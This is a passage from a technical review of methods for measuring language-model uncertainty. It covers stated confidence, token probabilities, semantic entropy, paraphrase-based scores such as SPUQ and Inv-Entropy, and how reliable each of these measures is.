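These values are for a temperature of 1. All four models were well above the baseline on TriviaQA. The values were much lower on Natural Questions, and within TriviaQA they were lowest for science and technology in every model. Cacioli writes that Gemma 2 has the least informative confidence on both datasets, but on Natural Questions the reported value for Mistral is lower than the one for Gemma 2.

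These differences affect how much accuracy a system gains by keeping only the half of its answers with the highest confidence. On TriviaQA, the gain is 26.3 percentage points for the Llama base model and 17.4 for Gemma 2. Gemma 2 still ends up more accurate, at 80.1% against 74.0%, because its accuracy was higher to begin with.

Beating the shuffled baseline shows that confidence and correctness are related, but not that the score measures the model's own uncertainty. A simulated signal from Xia and colleagues that reflects only question difficulty would score (ln 2 − 0.5) / ln 2 = 0.28 on this measure before binning, which is higher than three of the four models' scores on TriviaQA. Such a signal can beat the baseline because shuffling also breaks the link between confidence and difficulty. A stricter baseline would shuffle confidence only among different answers to the same question.

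The known answers can also be a source of stable error, as they were in earlier versions of the paper. In those versions, Cacioli reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, and on TriviaQA the two rankings were exact opposites. The program that marked the answers often rejected correct ones that came inside a longer sentence. Human judges found that it had rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's. After a correction, Mistral's accuracy rose by 13.3 points and its metacognitive information fell from 0.328 to 0.206. The rank correlation between metacognitive information and accuracy weakened from −1.00 to −0.80 on TriviaQA and was 0 on Natural Questions.

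Neither the shuffled baseline nor a confidence interval could have revealed this mistake, because the program marked the same answers wrong every time. Some of the problem remains, since 18.4% of the answers that the corrected program rejected turned out to be right in a further check by hand.

The saturation study also included three of these models, the instruction-tuned Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. Their token probabilities had AUROCs of 0.76 to 0.83 on TriviaQA, whereas stated confidence did not exceed 0.683 for any model in the saturation study. The comparison is rough because the questions and temperatures differed, but it suggests that these models' outputs can contain considerably more information about correctness than their stated confidence does.

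### What agreement between two signals can establish

When no answer key exists, researchers can compare two signals, which should agree to some extent if both measure uncertainty. Repeatability does not guarantee this agreement, because each signal can be repeatable without matching the other. Agreement does not establish calibration either, because two signals can agree and both be wrong.

Suppose two signals have the form

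X = u + b + e and Y = u + b + e′,

where u is the uncertainty of interest, b is a bias they share, and e and e′ are unrelated errors. If u and b are also unrelated, the covariance of X and Y is Var(u) + Var(b), so the shared bias raises their agreement just as real uncertainty does. With no variance in u, a variance of 100 in b and a variance of 25 in each error, the correlation is 100 / 125 = 0.80. Two signals might both respond to how familiar a question's wording is, for example, and agree closely for that reason.

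Low agreement also has several explanations. Suppose someone asks a model to name a port on the Suez Canal, and its sampled answers are split among Port Said, Ismailia and Suez. Semantic entropy is high because the answers differ in meaning, but the model should be confident in each because all three are correct. The signals disagree because semantic entropy measures the spread of answers, while the other signal measures confidence in a single answer. Noise also lowers the correlation, through the same square-root limit that applies to any criterion.

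*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares stated confidence with internal signals in 30 Llama, Mistral and Qwen models. On eight classification tasks, the internal signal was the probability of the chosen option among the permitted options. The researchers measured whether the two scores rise and fall together, whether they are close in value, and whether stated confidence matches accuracy.

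The average correlation between stated confidence and token probability across individual questions was only 0.135. Averaging each signal over all the questions for a given task, model and prompt gave a correlation of 0.48 between the averages. Settings with higher stated confidence therefore tend to have higher token probabilities, but this does not help a system decide whether to trust a particular answer.

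The three measures also gave different results for instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models had a slightly higher correlation than base models (0.172 against 0.118, a difference that could be due to chance), but their calibration error was clearly worse (0.287 against 0.191). Across all settings, a wider spread of stated confidence was associated with both a higher correlation and a larger gap between the two scores. Zhang and colleagues call stated confidence a lossy channel because many different internal probabilities can lead to the same stated number. They did not repeat the measurements to estimate reliability, so it is unclear how much of the low correlation is due to noise.

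For two tasks with free-form answers, the second signal was semantic entropy. Across the ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlation between stated confidence and sign-reversed semantic entropy was 0.15 to 0.59 on TriviaQA and −0.02 to 0.25 on CoQA, where questions refer to a passage and earlier questions. The same two signals can therefore agree moderately on one task and hardly at all on another.

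Zhang and colleagues also compared two internal measures on Qwen2.5-14B. Stated confidence correlated positively with the probability of the chosen option in 15 of 16 combinations of task and prompt, but negatively with the sign-reversed entropy over all options in 11 of the 16. They conclude that the two internal measures capture different aspects of reliability.

The study's design could explain the negative correlation more simply. For the comparison with entropy, the researchers also changed how they measured stated confidence. They put each option into the prompt in turn, asked the model for its confidence in that option, and averaged the results. A model that is sure of one option out of four might give 10, 0, 0 and 0, for an average of 2.5, while a model with no idea might give 5 each time, for an average of 5. Because the surer model has the lower average, one might expect a negative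 correlation even if every stated number were sensible.

### Praise, criticism and irrelevant remarks

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether remarks before a question change stated confidence. They used three remarks that praised the model ("Your last answer was perfect."), three that said its last answer was full of mistakes, and three that were irrelevant ("Yesterday I talked to my toaster about philosophy."). They ran this test with three models on the eight classification tasks. In a further test, they instructed the models to make their stated confidence reflect their token probabilities.

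| Text added to the prompt | Average stated confidence (0 to 10) | Correlation with token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to reflect token probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark raised stated confidence and lowered its correlation with token probabilities. The instruction had no significant effect on either. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the tone of a prompt can make a model sound more confident without a basis in its internal probabilities.

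The irrelevant remarks raised confidence by 0.23 points, more than criticism (0.18) and over half as much as praise (0.38). Much of the change may come from putting any extra sentence before the question, rather than from the sentence's tone. Zhang and colleagues compared each kind of remark with the original prompt but not with the irrelevant remarks, so the additional 0.15-point effect of praise could be noise.

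The irrelevant remarks are also the clearest test of invariance, because they have no bearing on the answer. Praise and criticism concern the model's ability, so they might be a reasonable basis for adjusting its confidence. In that case criticism should lower confidence, but average confidence rose after criticism. All of these changes in the average are between 2 and 4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The signal could therefore pass a test that allows the average to shift by 5 points, even though its agreement with token probabilities fell by a third or more. A change in either signal could explain that fall, since the remark was in the prompt when the model produced both.

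### Agreement between models

The second signal can also be another model's confidence. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, tested whether agreement among models about which questions they doubt confirms that each model knows its own limits. They used 20 models from seven developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models answered yes or no when asked whether they could solve a problem, for example without a passage of background text.

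On the factual tasks, the models largely agreed about which questions were hard. They differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they said no. An ICC for their underlying estimates of difficulty, with the models as raters, could be high, but it would show only that those estimates agree.

Moran and Whiting then compared pairs of models. If a model's confidence reflects its own abilities, the more confident model should do better on the questions where their confidence differs. The relationship between differences in confidence and differences in performance was close to zero, and it disappeared after they adjusted for overall accuracy. One model's confidence was about as informative about another model's performance as about its own.

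Moran and Whiting found that confidence appeared to predict performance when the set included questions that were trivial or impossible for every model, but the relationship collapsed when they removed the questions on which all the models agreed. Such questions can raise an ICC in the same way.

The study does not rule out a weak individual signal. Each model gave one yes-or-no judgment per question under one wording, which is a coarse measurement. The researchers did not estimate its reliability, so noise could hide small differences in the models' self-knowledge. The models also made most of these judgments before attempting the problem, so the judgments resemble P(IK) more than confidence in an answer.

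In mathematics, the more confident model did tend to perform better, but only in pairs that combined a reasoning model with a model of another kind. When asked whether they could solve a problem, the reasoning models tried to solve it first and based their reply on the attempt. This made their confidence more accurate, but it is weak evidence about whether they could have judged their ability beforehand.

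## Methods that read changes under rewording as uncertainty

Suppose someone asks a model the Suez question in five wordings, and it answers 1869 three times and 1859 twice. The change of answer is a problem for a researcher testing whether a confidence score is stable, because the scores then refer to different claims. Other methods use the change itself to measure uncertainty. A model that had learned the date well would give it under every wording, so the split between two years is evidence that this model hasn't learned it well.

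Models change their answers under rewording often enough for this to be useful. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave paraphrased questions to 13 models, which always chose the most probable token. GPT-4.1 solved 94% of the school math problems in their original wording, but on 15% of the problems the result depended on the wording. Average accuracy can stay the same despite such changes. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, Qwen3 1.7B's answers to the original wording were as accurate as its majority answers across paraphrases, but on 23% of the questions only one of the two was correct.

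### Invariant answers and invariant scores

Two claims about invariance are easy to confuse. The first is that the answer should stay the same when the question is reworded, since the year the canal opened doesn't depend on how anyone asks about it. The second is that the uncertainty score should stay the same whichever paraphrases a researcher happens to write, since the model's uncertainty about that year shouldn't depend on that choice.

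A method that counts how often a model's answer changes under rewording assumes that a perfect model would give the same answer to every wording, and it measures how far the real model falls short. The method's score must still be the same whichever set of wordings is used, which is possible even when the answers vary. For example, if the answers split three to two across five wordings and three to two across another five, both sets give the same score.

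Answers can also vary for reasons other than wording. If a model answers 1869 with 60% probability and 1859 with 40% under every wording of a question, sampling one prompt repeatedly reveals all of its uncertainty. But if one wording always produces 1869 and another always produces 1859, each prompt has a semantic entropy of zero, and the disagreement appears only when the question is reworded.

### Splitting the variance of the answers

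Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, measure both kinds of variation together:

1. Write several paraphrases of the question. "Who was the British Prime Minister after Arthur Balfour?" might become "Who succeeded Arthur Balfour as Prime Minister of Britain?"
2. Sample one or more answers to each paraphrase.
3. Convert each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
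4. Calculate the variance of each number across all the answers, and add up these variances. The sum is the uncertainty score.

The score splits exactly into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a paraphrase + variance between the paraphrase means.

For a simple example, replace the embedding with a single number, 1 for the answer 1869 and 0 for 1859, and use three paraphrases.

| Share of answers giving 1869 under each paraphrase | Within | Between | Total |
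|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 | 0.143 | 0.107 | 0.25 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

Half of all the answers give 1869 in both rows, so the total is the same, but the wording matters only in the first row. Generalizability theory would count variance between prompts as error in a confidence score, but Cox and colleagues count it as part of the uncertainty because the answer itself varies.

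The justification for random paraphrasing is that a model's true distribution of answers for a meaning is the average over all the ways of expressing it. The proof that random paraphrasing approaches this average uses a theorem about long-run averages, although the ordinary law of large numbers would be enough. Giving every wording equal weight is more questionable. People use some wordings far more often than others, so the average may not describe the answers that users get.

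Cox and colleagues tested the score on GPT-3.5 with 1,000 questions from each of two datasets. They call the outcome calibration, but they use AUROC, which measures discrimination.

| Sampling design | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| 6 answers to one wording | 0.790 | 0.668 |
| 1 answer to each of 6 wordings | 0.849 | 0.696 |
| 12 answers to one wording | 0.835 | 0.692 |
| 3 answers to each of 4 wordings | 0.874 | 0.711 |
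| 2 answers to each of 6 wordings | 0.864 | 0.720 |

One answer to each of six wordings did at least as well as twelve answers to one wording. Paraphrasing also raised the AUROC of semantic entropy from 0.756 to 0.803 on TriviaQA with six answers. Raising the sampling temperature improved the AUROC too, but unlike paraphrasing, it made the answers less accurate.

The benefit depended on the model. With twelve answers, going from one wording to six raised the AUROC of Llama 2-Chat from 0.792 to 0.836 on TriviaQA and from 0.681 to 0.731 on Natural Questions. The gains for the base version of Llama 2, which had no chat training, were 0.006 and 0.001. Cox and colleagues suggest that chat training makes a model more dependent on exact wording. The evidence comes from only one pair of models, and all the models in the study are now old.

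Their second argument for this conclusion is weaker. They calculate the share of the variance that lies between paraphrases and compare it with 1/s, where s is the number of answers per paraphrase. Sampling noise alone would produce a share of roughly 1/s, because the mean of s answers has 1/s of the variance of a single answer. With six answers to each of two paraphrases, the share on TriviaQA was 34% for the base model and 38% for the chat model, well above the baseline of 1/6, or 16.7%.

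However, when all twelve answers are the same, there is no variance to divide, and a small constant in the formula sets the share to exactly one half. If the reported figures are averages over questions, as the formula suggests, unanimous questions pull them toward 50%. A model that was completely insensitive to wording would average about 33% if half of its questions were unanimous. The chat model might therefore have the higher share because it repeats itself more often, though this problem does not affect the gains in AUROC.

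### SPUQ and Inv-Entropy

SPUQ (Sampling with Perturbation for Uncertainty Quantification) compares the answer to the original question with the answers to altered versions. It can rewrite the question, insert meaningless tokens, reword the system message (the general instructions that come before a conversation) or change the temperature. Wang and Zhang give its main formula as

confidence = Σ s(y₀, yᵢ) s(x₀, xᵢ) / Σ s(x₀, xᵢ),

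where x₀ and y₀ are the original question and answer, xᵢ and yᵢ are an altered question and its answer, and s is the similarity of two texts. Suppose three paraphrases have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6 to the original question, and their answers have similarities of 1, 1 and 0.2 to the original answer. The confidence is then (0.9 + 0.9 + 0.12) / 2.4 = 0.80, whereas a plain average of the answer similarities would be 0.73. The odd answer has less influence because its question was further from the original.

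The formula assumes that an ideal model gives answers with the same meaning to questions with the same meaning, and it relaxes this standard as the questions differ more in meaning. It also depends on how well s detects differences that matter. For example, a general measure of similarity may score "It opened in 1869" and "It opened in 1859" as nearly the same answer because they differ by only one digit.

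SPUQ also has a version that averages the model's stated confidence over the same altered prompts, which treats the effect of wording as noise. If a model gives a different answer to every prompt, each with 90% stated confidence, the average is 90%, while the main formula gives a low value.

Inv-Entropy makes the assumption about an ideal model explicit. Song, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Inv-Entropy*, write that such a model should respond similarly to equivalent inputs, and they support this with a simplified mathematical case. Let f* be the correct function from an input to a single number, and let f̂ be the model's version of it. If a researcher moves the input x by small random amounts of size σ, in directions that leave f* unchanged, then

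Var[f̂(x′)] / σ² ≈ ‖∇f̂(x)‖² sin²θ,

where x′ is the altered input and θ is the angle between the gradients of f̂ and f*, the directions in which each function increases fastest. The variance is large when the model responds to features of the input that have no bearing on the correct output.

The formula also shows that such a method cannot detect a constant error. If f̂ = f* + 10, the model is wrong by 10 for every input, but the two gradients are the same, so θ and the variance are both zero. A lack of variation therefore isn't evidence that the answer is right, even though variation is evidence that something is wrong.

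The score itself takes several steps:

1. Generate paraphrases and collect an answer to each.
2. Calculate the similarity between every pair of questions, and divide each row of the resulting table by its sum, so that it contains probabilities. Call this table Pₓ.
3. Do the same for the answers to get P_y.
4. Multiply the tables. Entry i on the diagonal of P_yPₓ is the probability of returning to question i after one random step to a similar answer and one to a similar question.
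5. Add up −p log p over the diagonal entries p.
6. Repeat with answers drawn at random from several samples per question, and average the results.

Song and colleagues treat a high score as a sign of uncertainty because it indicates that the model gives different answers to similar questions or similar answers to different questions.

A small calculation shows how much the score depends on the paraphrases. Suppose there are ten questions and the similarity measure gives every pair the same similarity. Every entry of Pₓ is then 0.1, and so is every entry of the product, so the score is ln 10 = 2.30 whatever the answers are. If the questions differ a little, so that each row of Pₓ has 0.19 on the diagonal and 0.09 elsewhere, ten identical answers still give 2.30, but ten unrelated answers give 3.16.

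The method therefore needs paraphrases that score low on the similarity measure, which makes it harder to preserve the original meaning. Song and colleagues' own algorithm for generating varied questions replaces keywords with synonyms or with broader or narrower terms, deletes words, and recombines pieces of sentences. Replacing "canal" with "waterway", for example, might change what the question is about. Song and colleagues acknowledge that altered questions may change in meaning, and say that weighting by similarity is meant to allow for this.

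### Tests against difficulty and correctness

Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, tested a simpler score they call perturbation inconsistency. They rewrote each problem in seven ways. For one dataset, these included a dialogue, a table of the answer options and a Chinese translation. The seven answers form 21 pairs, and the score is the share of pairs in which the answers differ. They compared this score with difficulty, defined as the share of other models that got the problem wrong.

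The main test used 500 problems from each of two collections of competition mathematics, HARP and E2H-AMC. For the four models with complete results, the Spearman correlation between inconsistency and difficulty was 0.474 to 0.585 on HARP and 0.489 to 0.583 on E2H-AMC. The averages for several signals were:

| Signal | HARP | E2H-AMC |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation inconsistency | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Semantic entropy, seven answers to the original wording | 0.509 | 0.508 |
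| Length of the solution | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Average entropy of the next-token probabilities | 0.236 | 0.262 |

Semantic entropy is the most useful comparison because it also uses seven answers but does not reword the prompt. Rewording adds only 0.02 to 0.05 to the correlation, so repeating one prompt gives most of the information about difficulty. Length does about as well and needs only one answer.

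These correlations are closer to the maximum possible than they appear, because the difficulty measure is noisy. When Bao and colleagues split the eight models into two groups of four in every possible way, the median correlation between the groups' difficulty rankings was 0.46 on HARP and 0.82 on E2H-AMC. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the error rate of seven models would have a reliability of about 0.60 and 0.89, so even a perfect signal would correlate with it at only about 0.78 on HARP and 0.94 on E2H-AMC.

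Difficulty for other models is not the same as one model's uncertainty, though. The score also describes the question rather than the answer given. On one easy HARP problem, Qwen3-8B answered the original wording incorrectly but all seven rewordings correctly. The inconsistency was 0, which accurately described the seven answers but did not indicate that the original one was wrong. A system that uses this score should return the majority answer across the wordings.

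The score also mixes disagreement with formatting failures. On another HARP problem, Qwen3-8B gave one option three times, another twice, and no readable answer twice. Bao and colleagues count unreadable answers as mismatches, which makes the inconsistency 17/21 = 0.81. It would be 0.60 for the five readable answers alone.

Bao and colleagues tested the matching share by using it to decide which of 280 questions to pass from a small model to GPT-5.5. They chose questions with intermediate consistency because the stronger model often fails on the hardest ones too. With Phi-4 as the small model and a target of passing on up to 20% of questions, accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 72.1% when questions were chosen at random. With Qwen3-8B, the gains over random choice were about 0.3 points, less than one question.

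Without rewording the prompts, Arana, Carandang and colleagues (2026) tested how well changes in a model's answer predict errors in *When Models Hesitate*. They sampled five answers from each of four models to each of 130 prompts (520 prompt-model pairs) and calculated the entropy of the answers.

| Five answers to the same prompt | Pairs | Majority answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All the same | 421 | 40 (9.5%) |
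| Not all the same | 99 | 61 (61.6%) |

So any disagreement is a strong warning. But the AUROC was only 0.68 for school math and 0.66 for multiple-choice questions, compared with 0.963 for prompts that impose a rule, such as writing a sentence without digits. For those prompts, the recorded "answer" was whether the output obeyed the rule, which is the same as whether it was correct. The score therefore depended on the answer key, and the other two values are better guides to ordinary questions.

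### Answers that are wrong under every wording

In 40 of the 101 errors that Arana and colleagues found, all five samples gave the same wrong answer, so the entropy was zero. Rewording the prompt would probably have exposed some of these errors, but perhaps not those caused by misconceptions the model had learned.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, estimated how many errors persist under rewording. They put factual questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using many paraphrases, instructions and sampling settings, and sorted the questions that each model had first answered incorrectly. If any of the variations led to the right answer, they called the error a semantic illusion. If none did and the model never expressed doubt, they called it a confabulation. (Farquhar and colleagues use the word for almost the opposite, an arbitrary error.)

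| Result across all variations | Instructions ask only for an answer | One instruction also allows "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Never right, never in doubt | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| Never right, in doubt at least once | 0.02 | 0.32 |

More than a third of the errors therefore persisted under every wording when the prompts asked only for an answer. The share with the same wrong answer throughout may be smaller, because this group also includes any question that received ten different wrong dates, which a variability score would easily detect. Testing more variations could lower the share but not raise it, since one correct answer removes a question from the group.

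Allowing the model to say "I don't know" moved most of these errors into the third row, but a single expression of doubt among all the variations is enough to move an error there, so this doesn't show that the model would usually admit doubt. The remaining errors were hard to detect by other means too. Seven detectors based on uncertainty missed an average of 50% of them, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions, though the results varied widely between detectors.

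Stronger models also make persistent errors. Faghih and colleagues marked each answer to SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, as correct, incorrect or not attempted. GPT-4.1 got the same mark under every wording on 70% of the questions. In the original wording, it was correct on 38% and declined to answer about 11%. Even if all of those results were stable, at least 21% of the questions must have had incorrect answers under every wording. That is about two fifths of the questions it got wrong in the original wording. (Again, the incorrect answers need not have been identical.)

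A stable result can also mean that the model keeps declining to answer. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were the two most stable models on SimpleQA, with marks that changed across wordings on only 4% and 5% of the questions. They answered no more than 1% correctly and declined to answer over 95%. A score that treats a refusal like any other answer would rate these models as highly certain, even though their refusals expressed uncertainty.

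### Checking the score on two sets of paraphrases

The simplest way to test whether a variability score is repeatable is to write two separate sets of paraphrases for every question, calculate the score on each set, and correlate the two scores across questions. The following invented example uses five paraphrases per set, and the score is the share of pairs of answers that don't match. Each letter stands for a different answer.

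| Question | Answers, set 1 | Answers, set 2 | Score, set 1 | Score, set 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | A A A A A | A A A A A | 0 | 0 |
| Q2 | A A A B A | A C A A A | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Q3 | A B A A C | B B A A B | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Q4 | A B C D A | C E B F D | 0.9 | 1.0 |

The model gives six different answers to Q4, so its answer under one wording barely predicts its answer under another. But Q4's score is high on both sets. Across the four questions, the correlation between the scores and ICC(3,1) are both 0.98, so the measurement of how much the answers vary hardly changes between sets. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the mean of the two scores would have a reliability of 0.99.

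Real scores from so few paraphrases would be noisier. Suppose each wording independently has a 70% chance of producing one answer and a 30% chance of producing another. The expected share of non-matching pairs is 0.42, but with seven wordings the score has a standard deviation of 0.17, and about 8% of the time all seven answers agree, which gives a score of zero. A zero from one set of seven may therefore be due to chance, in which case a second set would often give a nonzero score.

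The correlations that Bao and colleagues report on HARP imply a reliability of at least 0.22 to 0.34, because a measurement's correlation with another variable cannot exceed the square root of the measurement's reliability. Comparing results from two sets of rewordings would give a direct estimate.

Kim and colleagues ran a related check on their error labels by drawing smaller sets from a pool of 30 paraphrases. About ten paraphrases were enough for a kappa of 0.8 with the labels from the whole pool. This is encouraging, but some of the agreement comes from the overlap between each smaller set and the pool. Comparing two sets of ten with no paraphrase in common would be a stricter test.

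The two sets of paraphrases also need to differ in the ways that wording will vary when the score is used. If one language model writes both sets, they may be similar in style, and the correlation will show only that the score is repeatable for paraphrases of that kind. Using a different writer for each set tests whether the score is repeatable across writers. As in any perturbation test, the baseline is how much repeated answers to a single wording vary.
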